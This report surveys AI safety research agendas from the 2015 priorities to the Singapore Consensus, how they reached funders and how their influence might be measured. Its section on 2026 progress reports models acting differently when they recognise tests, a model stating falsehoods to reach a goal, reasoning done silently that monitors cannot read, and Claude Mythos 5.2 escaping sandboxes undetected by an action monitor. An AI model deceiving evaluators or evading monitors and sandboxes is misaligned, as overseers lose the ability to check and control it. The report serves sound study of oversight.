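| Problem | Nearest passage in the 2015 priorities | Examples of earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Secure test-beds | Tests of GPT-4 (2023), Shevlane and colleagues (2023) |
| Interpretability | How learned concepts carry over | Zeiler and Fergus (2013), Anthropic (2024) |
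| Faithful reasoning | None | Turpin and colleagues (2023) |
| Open-weight safeguards | None | Qi and colleagues (2023) |
| Tracing models and content | None | Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) |

The Singapore Consensus therefore can't have started research on any of them. The dates in its reference list support this, since 96 of the 148 works are from 2024 or 2025 and another 24 are from 2023. The document seems mainly to record what the field had recently decided was important, which is to be expected because the drafters began with other people's frameworks.

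Research on evaluations was already growing before May 2025, so any growth since then may simply have continued that trend. The Singapore Consensus would deserve some credit only if research on its topics grew faster than their earlier trend, or if a funder cited it.

The Singapore Consensus did point to a few gaps. It cited a survey that had found too little research on "model organisms", AI systems with a deliberately planted flaw that researchers use to test safety methods, as medical researchers use mice. The model with the hidden objective was one of these systems.

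The omissions from the 2015 priorities don't necessarily show poor foresight. Nobody could measure how much a chatbot helped people make viruses when no chatbot could hold a useful conversation about biology. Interpretability is the exception, since researchers already had neural networks to study and some of the methods for studying them.

### What had become urgent by 2026

Bengio and colleagues single out evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 often wrote that it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that its results weren't reliable evidence of how the model would behave outside tests. Regulators faced a similar problem with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them, although in that case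 engineers had programmed the deception.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations, recognises 80% of tests, and behaves perfectly in the tests it recognises. Evaluators would see misbehaviour in only 2% of tests, a fifth of the true rate, and running more tests of the same kind wouldn't correct the error. Bengio and colleagues suggest removing the clues that let models recognise tests and giving outside testers better access to models.

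Bengio and colleagues' examples of rising misuse include a September 2025 attempt to use Claude for largely automated cyberattacks, which Anthropic detected and blocked. By one estimate, the number of realistic AI videos that appear to show child sexual abuse rose by over 26,000% between 2024 and 2025, though from a low starting point. Bengio and colleagues ask for harder tests of hacking ability, more uplift studies, and shared filters that keep abusive material and weapons protocols out of training data. They consider the filters an area of mutual interest because no developer gains from having such material.

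These problems are more pressing because open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind closed ones, so a safeguard on a closed model delays the spread of a dangerous ability by only about that long.

Another new concern is what developers do with models before releasing them. Companies first use their strongest models internally, including to build new models and check their safety, and outsiders may know little about this use. Bengio and colleagues want basic measurements, such as how much research AI does and whether automated safety research is keeping up with automated capabilities research.

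### Progress and setbacks by December 2026

Safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model break its rules, have improved the most clearly. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025), testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) once needed minutes to find a jailbreak that worked on almost any request. For a later generation of models, they needed several hours, about 40 times as long. They still succeeded with every system they tested.

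Safeguards for open-weight models have also improved somewhat. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's training data. The model was more than ten times as resistant to later training on that subject as models with safeguards added after training. The best unlearning methods now survive several hundred steps of hostile training, whereas dozens were often enough to defeat safeguards in 2025, but an attacker can still run several hundred steps with little computing power. Models also now make fewer factual errors, although researchers have documented cases in which a model stated something false to achieve a goal.

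The results for interpretability are mixed. Some developers now use it to supplement their safety tests and to monitor a model's internal activity while it runs. János Kramár, who helped draft the 2015 priorities, has worked on such monitors at Google DeepMind. The 2025 edition said that these techniques "uniquely" allow people to assess what goes on inside a model. The 2026 edition is more cautious and says it is unclear how much practical value they add beyond simpler methods.

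Monitoring has become harder. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. An earlier AISI report, published in May 2026 and based partly on 25 expert interviews, examined how such oversight might weaken. AISI introduced it under the title *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

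One of these properties is a model's need to write down its working. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in AISI's tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that can do that much without written steps can also do more planning that overseers can't read.

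OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that this is a side effect of ordinary progress. Models that are better at predicting text are also better at reasoning without writing it down. Further training by trial and error can make them better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals. OpenAI's researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent. This is a problem for OpenAI, whose safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) have relied partly on written reasoning.

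AISI also tested whether models could escape from a sandbox, a restricted computing environment, without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. 凤凰网 adds that the tested model was a pre-release version with its safety protections switched off, and that the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The result shows that models are getting better at evading a simple monitor under favourable conditions, but it doesn't show how often a released model would try. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) mentions real incidents in which AI systems failed to behave as intended, including one during the institute's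 own testing.

Weaker monitoring also makes evaluation awareness harder to detect. Apollo's testers knew that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested only because the model wrote this down. If a later model suspects the same thing without writing it down, its testers may accept good results that they would otherwise have thrown out.

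## How the agendas reached funders

The 2015 priorities had a donor ten days after the Puerto Rico meeting ended, and within six months the Future of Life Institute had chosen 37 teams to fund. The Singapore Consensus appears to have no fund of its own, so its effect on research spending is much harder to trace.

### Elon Musk's pledge and the call for proposals

CSER (2015) announced on 15 January that Elon Musk, one of its advisers, was giving $10 million for research on safe and beneficial AI. The Future of Life Institute would run the programme, and most of the money would go to technical research. According to the Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Musk said he was giving because leading AI researchers were calling safety important and he agreed. This is unusually direct evidence that a convened agenda attracted money, although Musk was responding to the researchers'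 agreement that the subject mattered, not to any particular problem on their list. He had also spoken at the meeting, so he may have been ready to give anyway.

The list itself had more influence on the Future of Life Institute's call for proposals. The institute issued the call the same month and referred applicants to the priorities document for examples. *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) has the same four computer science headings and repeats some of the questions almost word for word, including the one about how a self-driving car should weigh injury against material cost. The institute added education and outreach, which had no heading in the 2015 priorities. It also accepted proposals for any project that would make AI more robust or beneficial, even on a topic the list left out.

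### How the institute chose 37 teams

Proposals had to be "topical" and "impactful". A topical project aimed to make AI more robust or beneficial, not just more capable. Priority went to research that would still help if future AI far surpassed current systems.

Impact meant expected benefit per dollar. Reviewers considered scientific merit, feasibility, the team's qualifications and whether the work might open new lines of research. They also, at least informally, multiplied a project's chance of success by its importance if it succeeded. A project with a 10% chance of a result worth 100 points would therefore beat one with an 80% chance of a result worth 10.

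The institute wanted to fund work that would not otherwise happen. It told applicants that projects suited to its grants would generally be poor candidates for funding from companies or the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic science.

Applicants sent short proposals by 1 March, and those who got through the first round sent full ones by 17 May. According to *Making a Difference*, the Future of Life Institute's annual report for 2015, 300 researchers asked for a total of $105 million, and 16 reviewers judged the proposals. The institute chose about one applicant in eight and awarded about one dollar for every 15 requested.

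Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, joined as a second funder while the reviews were under way. It looked through the first-round proposals and concluded that Musk's $6 million for the round wouldn't cover all the promising ones. It contributed $1,186,000, enough for the round to fund every proposal that the review panel rated among the strongest.

The extra money also solved an accounting problem. Musk's gift had to pay out evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. If the institute had spent $500,000 of the first year's money on one-year projects, $500,000 would have had no recipient in each of the next two years unless new projects started. Open Philanthropy put no such restriction on its grant, and its staff persuaded several teams to spread their spending over more years.

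The institute told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, although its call for proposals had suggested $100,000 to $500,000 per project. Ten of the 32 project grants were under $100,000, three of them by less than $2,000. Open Philanthropy thought that this pressure and the long application forms might have led some strong teams to withdraw. It suspected that this was partly why the grants under-represented deep learning, which later produced nearly all the systems that the Singapore drafters worried about. Only two of the winning project summaries mention deep learning by name, and those two projects received about 2% of the money.

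### Where the money went

The Future of Life Institute has published different totals for its 2015 grants. Its annual report gives $7.1 million, close to the combined $7.186 million from Musk, who gave $6 million, and Open Philanthropy. The 37 awards listed in the same report add up to $6,704,830. *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a later page, gives $6.5 million and no reason for the change. The listed amounts were recommendations, so the later total may be lower because some teams received less than planned, but this is a guess.

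The table groups the listed awards by part of the 2015 priorities, based on each project's title and summary. AI policy and forecasting have their own row because the institute asked for them separately.

| Subject | Grants | Share of grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 3 | 8% | $345,318 | 5% |
| Law and ethics | 6 | 16% | $1,053,892 | 16% |
| Verification | 5 | 14% | $784,213 | 12% |
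| Validity | 9 | 24% | $1,499,138 | 22% |
| Security | 1 | 3% | $98,532 | 1% |
| Control | 5 | 14% | $750,000 | 11% |
| AI policy and forecasting | 5 | 14% | $1,793,930 | 27% |
| Education and general meetings | 3 | 8% | $379,807 | 6% |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Three projects on building ethics into machines, worth $675,000 together, count here as law and ethics but could also count as validity. Moving them would raise validity's share of the money to 32%.

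The institute had expected to spend roughly 50% on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics, and 15% on education. By this count, computer science received 47%, policy 27%, law, ethics and economics 21%, and education 6%. CSER's statement that most of the money would go to technical research is true only if the three machine-ethics projects count as technical, which raises the computer science share to 57%.

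The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. It was more than four times the next largest and made up 22% of the money. Other policy and forecasting projects received only 6% of the rest. The applicants argued that safety strategies might take decades to put in place, so somebody had to work them out before AI surpassed people. They cited nuclear fission as a technology for which policy had come too late.

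Security was one of the four computer science headings, but it received only one grant. Benjamin Rubinstein of the University of Melbourne got $98,532 to build tools that test how easily an attacker can mislead a learning system.

Several of the more specific questions had no grant devoted mainly to them: how a self-driving car should hand control to its driver, how to build containers for AI systems that might behave badly, how far privacy should limit surveillance, and whether GDP would remain a useful measure. Bostrom's centre did hold a workshop that touched on surveillance. Labour economics received little funding. Michael Webb of Stanford got $76,318 to study taxes and subsidies on the way to a fully automated economy, and Moshe Vardi of Rice University got $69,000 for a one-day summit on the future of work. The institute kept rejected proposals confidential, so outsiders can't tell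 whether reviewers turned down work on the missing subjects or nobody proposed any.

At least five of the lead grantees had attended the Puerto Rico conference: Russell, Selman, Bostrom, Heather Roff and Jacob Steinhardt. Their grants made up 31% of the money, mostly because of the grant to Bostrom's centre. This could be favouritism, or the organisers may simply have invited the people already working on the subject. Open Philanthropy's staff attended the final panel meeting and thought the panel's decisions reflected the quality of the proposals, without undue preference for either mainstream academics or the existing AI safety community.

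### What the grants produced

The Future of Life Institute's *Making a Difference* for 2016 claims 43 published, peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees organised or attended. The paper count is too high. The programme's page lists 43 publications, but it gives no journal, conference or workshop for eight of them. Most of those eight are technical reports, working papers or preprints, and one dates from 2013, two years before the grants. Another seven are workshop papers, which usually get a lighter review. That leaves 28 papers in journals or conference proceedings, a respectable number for 18 months of work.

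A count of papers also doesn't show how many were about safety. Some are about general methods for calculating probabilities. The institute justified these by saying they might eventually make AI systems easier to verify.

The link from agenda to result is clearest for Stuart Russell, who received the largest project grant, $342,727. His proposal promised a "cooperative, game-theoretic extension of inverse reinforcement learning". In 2016 Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues published this extension, now called an assistance game, and then used it to study whether an AI system would let a person switch it off. The topic was on the 2015 list of research priorities, but Russell had helped to write that list, so the grant funded a plan he probably already had.

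Owain Evans of Oxford received $227,212 to work on how a system could infer what people want even when they act irrationally. Evans and colleagues wrote algorithms that allow for procrastination and mistaken beliefs. In 2018 the institute gave out another $2 million of Musk's pledge, including a second grant to Evans, for $225,000. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists the project as "Factored Cognition", an approach in which people split a hard question into parts small enough to answer separately. By then Evans had moved from learning what people want towards what the Singapore drafters call scalable oversight.

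The 2018 round focused on AI with broad, human-like abilities. Its ten grants included work on preventing a dangerous race between developers, a subject that had barely featured in 2015.

Paul Christiano of Berkeley received only $50,000, to study systems that do what a human overseer would have told them to do. Two years later, Christiano was first author on a paper in which OpenAI and DeepMind researchers trained systems on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. The paper became a foundation of learning from human feedback, the method that chatbot developers adopted. The two projects share an aim, but Christiano was at OpenAI by then, and there is no good reason to credit a $50,000 grant with the result.

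In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) wrote that $49,310 from the institute and $8,700 from another funder would together pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

### Open Philanthropy's verdict

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) assesses the programme after a year and a half. It doesn't name most of the projects, to protect their reputations, but it sorts many of them into groups, which may overlap:

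- four looked particularly likely to help the field grow;
- nine more were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and probably wouldn't have happened without the programme;
- six were about policy or strategy, and at least some of these would probably have gone ahead anyway;
- eight went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who would probably have done similar work regardless.

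Open Philanthropy saw promise in 13 of the 37 grants, a decent share for a first attempt in a new field. The reviewers had little confidence in these judgements, though, because they hadn't examined the projects in depth.

Open Philanthropy also tried to estimate what its own $1,186,000 had changed. About eight of the winning projects had been below the funding cut-off when it decided to contribute, so its contribution came to roughly $148,000 for each of them. Six of the eight had gone fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected. The estimate is uncertain, because without the extra money the institute might have trimmed other grants and funded some of the eight anyway.

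According to the review, some projects seemed to address safety in name only, while the researchers carried on with work they would have done anyway. This could happen with any agenda that has money attached, because applicants have an incentive to use the funder's vocabulary. Benja Fallenstein's proposal for MIRI opened with the 2015 priorities document, and Long Ouyang's described "valid behavior" as a goal of AI. But MIRI had been working on the same problems before the conference, so the shared wording is evidence that applicants had read the call, and little evidence of whether it changed their plans.

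The reviewers were not independent, as the review makes clear. Daniel Dewey, who supplied many of the judgements, had co-written the 2015 priorities and helped the institute run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy. Howie Lempel had been Open Philanthropy's main contact for the programme, so he was partly judging his own work. Dario Amodei, one of Open Philanthropy's scientific advisers, had sat on the review panel and championed 11 first-round proposals, four of which eventually won grants. Steinhardt was both a grantee and a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. The institute's staff also read the review before publication. These ties make the favourable judgements less convincing, but the reviewers also admitted doubts that promotional material would have left out. Lempel, for instance, thought the programme had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his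 time.

The agenda may also have influenced much larger funders. An NSF programme director contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and Russell pressed for an NSF call on systems that monitor and assess themselves to include wording similar to the institute's own call. Open Philanthropy's staff also wondered if interest around the grants had encouraged an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the American military's research agency, but they had no specific evidence. The evidence for influence on the NSF is stronger because it involves a named person, a known contact and a particular text. A few sentences in an NSF call can affect more researchers than a $7 million programme, though nobody has shown how many this call affected.

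### Looking for money after Singapore

One reason for agreeing on priorities, according to the Singapore conference's website, is to make research and development more effective. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, Singapore officials also presented the Consensus as a way to involve universities in safety research. They didn't mention any funding, and no donor has offered money as Musk did.

The most direct official link between the agendas and funding is a January 2026 speech in which Josephine Teo presented Singapore's national plan for AI research. MDDI's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026) puts the plan at more than S$1 billion for 2025 to 2030. In the speech, *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week*, Teo mentioned the Singapore Consensus while describing a recent meeting with Bengio. However, the plan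 covers public AI research in general, and the mention doesn't show that the Consensus shaped the budget.

AI Singapore, the national AI programme, announced its *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025* on 15 April 2025, 11 days before the experts met, so the published Consensus can't have inspired it. Yet the call's themes seem a much better match than those of the other Singapore programme. They include "Control of Agents", with alignment, safety and evaluation as subtopics, and "Social Resilience", both of which resemble headings in the Singapore documents. Officials in the same small country may have been discussing the same ideas.

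The call also goes beyond the Consensus. Its other two themes are discrimination and copyright, and each project must pair technical researchers with people from the social sciences or humanities. Singapore was therefore already funding some of the interdisciplinary work that the Consensus left out. A team can receive up to S$1.2 million, of which up to S$900,000 is for the technical side.

Other funders had also announced research funding before the Singapore meeting. In November 2024 the international network of AI safety institutes announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy opened a $40 million call for technical safety research, which closed before the meeting.

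Programmes that came after the Singapore Consensus are at least late enough to have been influenced by it. The largest is the Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*, reports that its first round supported teams in eight countries, with an average of £450,000 per project. At about $36 million, that round was roughly five times the size of the whole 2015 programme. The backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, and the Canadian and Australian institutes. Competitors jointly funding research they can all use is close to what the Singapore drafters mean by an area of mutual interest. But companies can reach that idea without reading the Consensus, and other industries have long shared research costs.

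A 2026 funding call about groups of AI agents is worded more like the Singapore documents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* names its partners as Schmidt Sciences (a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt), Google DeepMind, Google.org and ARIA, a British government research agency. According to the foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, the funders want ways to monitor and control large networks of agents, and infrastructure that lets agents deal with each other safely. The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus recommends much the same. However, the funders cite Dafoe and colleagues (2021) and Hammond and colleagues (2025) to support their case for looking beyond individual models, and these earlier papers are a likelier source of the idea.

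Two smaller programmes in Singapore also overlap with the agenda. The *Seed Grant Call* from the National University of Singapore's Artificial Intelligence Institute offers up to S$250,000 for early work in several fields, including "Responsible and Safe AI". *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship*, from SASH, advertises a three-month programme that began in September 2026, with S$5,000 a month, housing, and up to US$30,000 of computing power per project. Its mentors, like the contributors to the Consensus, come from both Chinese and Western institutions. Subjects as broad as "safe AI" match almost any safety agenda, so the overlap is weak evidence of influence.

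### Influence without a fund

Open Philanthropy described the 2015 competition as the first formal call for proposals in AI safety. Academics interested in the subject had few other places to apply, so the research priorities document behind the call could affect what they proposed. By 2025, governments, companies and foundations were all funding safety research and had their own experts to choose topics. The Singapore Consensus therefore depended less on finding a donor, but it was also less likely to determine what funders paid for.

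The Consensus could still change spending in ways that a list of winning projects would not show. If reading it had led reviewers for the Alignment Project to pick three projects they would otherwise have rejected, it would have redirected £1.35 million at the average grant size, and only the reviewers would know why.

Funders could make an agenda's influence easier to check with almost no extra work. A call for proposals could name the agenda that each topic came from, and reviewers could record whether it affected their decisions. The Future of Life Institute named the source agenda in its 2015 call, which is why its grants can be compared with the priorities.

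## Measuring whether research followed

The Future of Life Institute's grants connect the 2015 priorities to 37 teams, but most people who have worked on AI safety since then never received one. Crediting an agenda with their work requires evidence that the agenda caused it.

### Why a match is not enough

If hundreds of papers on a topic appear in the few years after an agenda asks for research on it, the agenda may have prompted them. But the researchers and the drafters may have reacted to the same event, such as the release of a new kind of AI system, or the drafters may have listed the topic because their colleagues were already moving into it. This last explanation is at least partly true of the Singapore Consensus, because its drafters started from existing frameworks.

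One way to test whether an agenda influenced research is to compare a topic it includes with a similar one the drafters left out. In a hypothetical case, an agenda published in 2020 includes Topic A but not Topic B, which uses similar methods and appears at the same conferences.

| | Papers in 2019 | Papers in 2023 | Share in 2019 | Share in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A (on the agenda) | 100 | 300 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
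| Topic B (left out) | 60 | 180 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| All AI papers | 10,000 | 20,000 | 100% | 100% |

The agenda's estimated effect on Topic A is zero, even though the topic has tripled and its share of the field has risen by half, which the drafters might well claim as a success. Topic B has also tripled, so the best guess is that Topic A would have reached 3 × 100 = 300 papers without the agenda, as it did with it. If Topic A had reached 360 papers, the estimate would be 60 extra papers.

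The comparison works only if both topics were growing at the same rate before 2020 and the agenda had no effect on Topic B. If researchers entered the field because of Topic A and then switched to Topic B, the comparison would hide a real effect.

### Three measures and what they miss

Citations show that an author knew about an agenda, but not that it changed what the author did. *Status drives how we cite* (2020) reports a survey in which 9,380 researchers explained 17,154 of their own citations. In 54% of cases, the work they cited had influenced them little or not at all. Such citations went mostly to papers that few others cite, so a famous agenda may have influenced a larger share of the people who cite it. Citations also don't capture influence that passes from person to person. A student may choose a topic because a supervisor came back from a conference excited about it, without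 the student ever reading the conference's report.

Topic shares, the percentages of a field's papers on each topic, show what researchers worked on but not why. They also depend heavily on how the person counting defines each topic.

Only researchers can say why they chose a topic, but people forget where their ideas came from, and someone who has taken a funder's money has an incentive to praise the funder's agenda. Interviews also take time, so studies based on them tend to be small.

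### Follow-ups in conservation and medicine

A 2008 conservation meeting is a close parallel to the two AI meetings. Through discussions and votes, scientists and practitioners agreed on 100 questions whose answers would do the most for biodiversity. *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* (Jucker, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) later checked which questions researchers had worked on.

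The team scored each question for relevance and effort. To score relevance, 222 conservation scientists and practitioners each rated ten randomly chosen questions on a scale of 1 to 10. To score effort, the team counted review articles published since 2009, reasoning that a topic with many reviews has usually attracted a lot of research. Their searches returned 23,611 reviews. They assessed 6,934 of these, sampling 100 at random for any question that had more, and judged 2,142 to be pertinent.

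Relevance and effort were weakly related, with a correlation of 0.29. Twenty-one questions scored above the midpoint for relevance but below it for effort, many of them about freshwater ecosystems, the role of society, or whether conservation measures work. If relevance and effort had been unrelated, about 25 questions would have been in that group, so research effort matched the priorities only slightly better than chance.

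Even the weak match is hard to interpret. People gave higher ratings to topics they knew well, and they may have known those topics because so many researchers already worked on them. Jucker and colleagues say their results can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that researchers chose the most pressing problems. They also didn't compare the listed questions with questions left off the list, so their study measures how well researchers covered the agenda, not how much it influenced them.

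By July 2016, other works had cited the original list 229 times, and 70 of those citations (31%) used it to justify research on one of its topics. Such a citation is stronger evidence of influence than a passing mention, but an author who had already planned a study of wetlands could cite the list just to make the study sound more important.

In medicine, Synnot, Tong and colleagues note in *Evaluation of the Cochrane Consumers and Communication Group's systematic review priority-setting project* (2020) that people rarely evaluate priority-setting exercises. For *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* (2020), Staley, Crowe and colleagues interviewed 20 people who between them were familiar with 25 of the alliance's partnerships. Thirteen had led a partnership, three were patients who had attended a workshop, and four were researchers or funders who had worked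 with the resulting priorities. Interviews can reveal why a priority did or didn't lead to a study, which a count of papers can't, but most of these interviewees had a stake in the findings.

Research is easier to attribute to an agenda when the people who wrote the agenda also do the research. A network of children's emergency departments in the UK and Ireland published its priorities in 2015, after collecting 60 questions from its members in two rounds of surveys. *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* reports that studies across several hospitals have since addressed most of the priorities and helped to change national guidelines. This is the network's assessment of its own work, and "most" is imprecise. Still, the network had hospitals and members ready to run the studies, which neither the Puerto Rico nor the Singapore group had.

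### How fast AI safety research has grown

Several recent studies use language models to sort conference papers by topic. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 to 2026. It counts 2,328 as safety papers, and their annual share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Silva mainly argues that safety research ignores harm to Black people, but also reports that safety's share of papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%.

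*Brainrot* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes discrimination and hate speech, and its results look quite different.

| Study | Definition of safety | Earlier share | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Mainly advanced AI | 1.0% (2022) | 6.1% |
| Silva | Mainly advanced AI | 1.5% (2023) | 6.4% |
| *Brainrot* | Broad | 9% (2022) | 12% |

Between 2022 and 2025, safety's share grew sixfold under the narrow definition but only by a third under the broad one. Much of the recent growth is therefore in work on advanced AI. Someone who wanted to show that an agenda had succeeded could choose the narrow definition because it gives the larger increase.

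The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University counts English-language articles of all kinds, not just papers from the main conferences. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023. The annual number rose by 312%, but safety made up only about 2% of AI research. ETO's definition of AI safety is very broad, and its classifier makes mistakes.

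A simple before-and-after test can't show whether research followed the 2015 priorities, because almost everything in AI has grown. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) compares five subfields and finds that publication sped up after 2015 in all of them. The 2015 priorities gave self-driving cars far more attention than medicine, but other ETO figures, from *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, show faster growth in medicine. Research on AI in medicine grew by 213% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 165% for research on autonomy, which includes self-driving technology. This comparison is crude because most research on autonomy isn't about safety, and the data start four years after the agenda.

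AI ethics is a better comparison for safety, since its papers appear at many of the same conferences and the Singapore Consensus has no heading for fairness. Silva finds that ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of papers from 2020 to 2025, while safety overtook it. But safety's share had already jumped from 1.5% to 4.0% between 2023 and 2024, before the Singapore experts met.

The topics of safety papers don't closely follow the agendas either. By Silva's count, interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of safety papers. Deception, biological risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, and methods for controlling untrustworthy models together account for only 28 of 2,182 papers, though several of these subjects are central to the Singapore Consensus. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* finds more papers on the same four subjects,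 101, partly because it includes 2026, but that is still only about 4% of its total.

These figures probably understate the work on such subjects, because conference counts leave out company reports, preprints and blog posts. For example, a company that tests whether its new model can help with biological weapons usually publishes the result in a document released with the model.

### What companies publish

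For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) searched the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and preprints whose first author worked at one of the three, for research on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse. They found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 and assigned each to one approach.

| Approach | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
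| Improving human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms | 1 | 1% |
| Safety among several AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 | 0% |

Companies keep some research secret, so Delaney and colleagues also asked whether each approach would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They didn't expect incentives to improve much in three neglected areas: model organisms, safety among several AI systems, and safety by design. Research on model organisms, for instance, could alarm the public or give a court evidence that a company knew about a danger. They suggested that governments, philanthropists and universities might need to support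 these areas.

They expected companies to do more research on controlling untrusted models if outsiders showed that such control worked. They also warned that a zero in the table doesn't mean a company did nothing. DeepMind, for example, had a team studying interactions among AI systems, but the search didn't include its papers.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) partly updates this work, reusing some of the data and adding Meta, Microsoft and six American universities. It covers 1,178 papers on safety and reliability up to March 2025. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes problems in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, or errors in medicine and finance. The Singapore drafters had a similar concern when they proposed field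 tests of AI's effects on society.

Later conference data suggest that model organisms are still neglected. Of the 2,328 papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, five were on model organisms and 45 were on safety among several AI systems. These counts include papers from outside the companies, so they can't show whether the companies changed course.

Even counting one company's output is difficult. Finke, in *How much of AI labs' research is safety?*, used a language model to classify publications by title and found that the share about safety was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. A reader pointed out that the count had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog. Another noted that the companies publish little of their work on making language models more capable, so nobody outside can calculate what fraction of their total research is about safety.

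### Who cites the agendas, and why

Nobody seems to have sorted the works that cite either AI agenda by why they cite it, as Jucker and colleagues did for conservation. A few examples show how people use the two documents.

Amodei and colleagues mention the 2015 priorities near the end of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in a discussion of related efforts, and describe them as covering several other topics and having less on accidents. The citation gives no sign that the 2015 list determined their choice of problems, but it may understate the connection, since one of them, Jacob Steinhardt, had been at the Puerto Rico conference.

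Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used the 2015 paper to find other safety papers, treating it as a landmark in the literature rather than as advice on what to study. By 2024, newer overviews of the field were available. Delaney and colleagues name seven main sources for their list of approaches to safety. The oldest is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and the 2015 priorities are not among them.

The Singapore Consensus appears to have been used as such a map already. Silva adapted a list of safety topics from an agenda by Anthropic and a 2025 agenda by Bengio and colleagues, which is probably the Consensus. O'Brien and colleagues cite the Consensus as lacking a ranking, which their own survey supplied. That survey finished before the Consensus came out, so it can't have been a response to it.

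None of the researchers in these examples say that they chose a problem because an agenda recommended it. Five examples are far too few to show that nobody did.

### Rival explanations

The success of large language models explains the timing best. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and safety's share of conference papers rose sharply over the next two years. ETO found that research on language models grew by 886% between 2019 and 2024, far more than research on autonomy or medicine. The models also changed what safety researchers studied. Robustness to deliberate attacks was the largest safety topic at the three machine learning conferences from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh likewise assume that deep learning caused part of the growth they found from 2016 onwards.

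Language models also led to both the research and the Singapore Consensus. Similarly, research on agents since 2025 will match *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which Casper and Mindermann (2026) helped to write, because both followed the spread of agents.

Companies' incentives explain which kinds of safety research they publish. Safety by design is a useful test because the agendas call for it but companies have little incentive to pursue it. The 2015 priorities included mathematical guarantees, which don't help a company sell a chatbot, and the three companies published two papers on the subject in two and a half years. They published 31 papers on improving learning from human feedback, which makes chatbots more useful, although the 2015 document barely anticipated the method. Interpretability fits this explanation less well because it has few obvious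 commercial uses. Delaney and colleagues note that it is at least fairly safe to publish, whereas a paper on defending a model against attack can help attackers.

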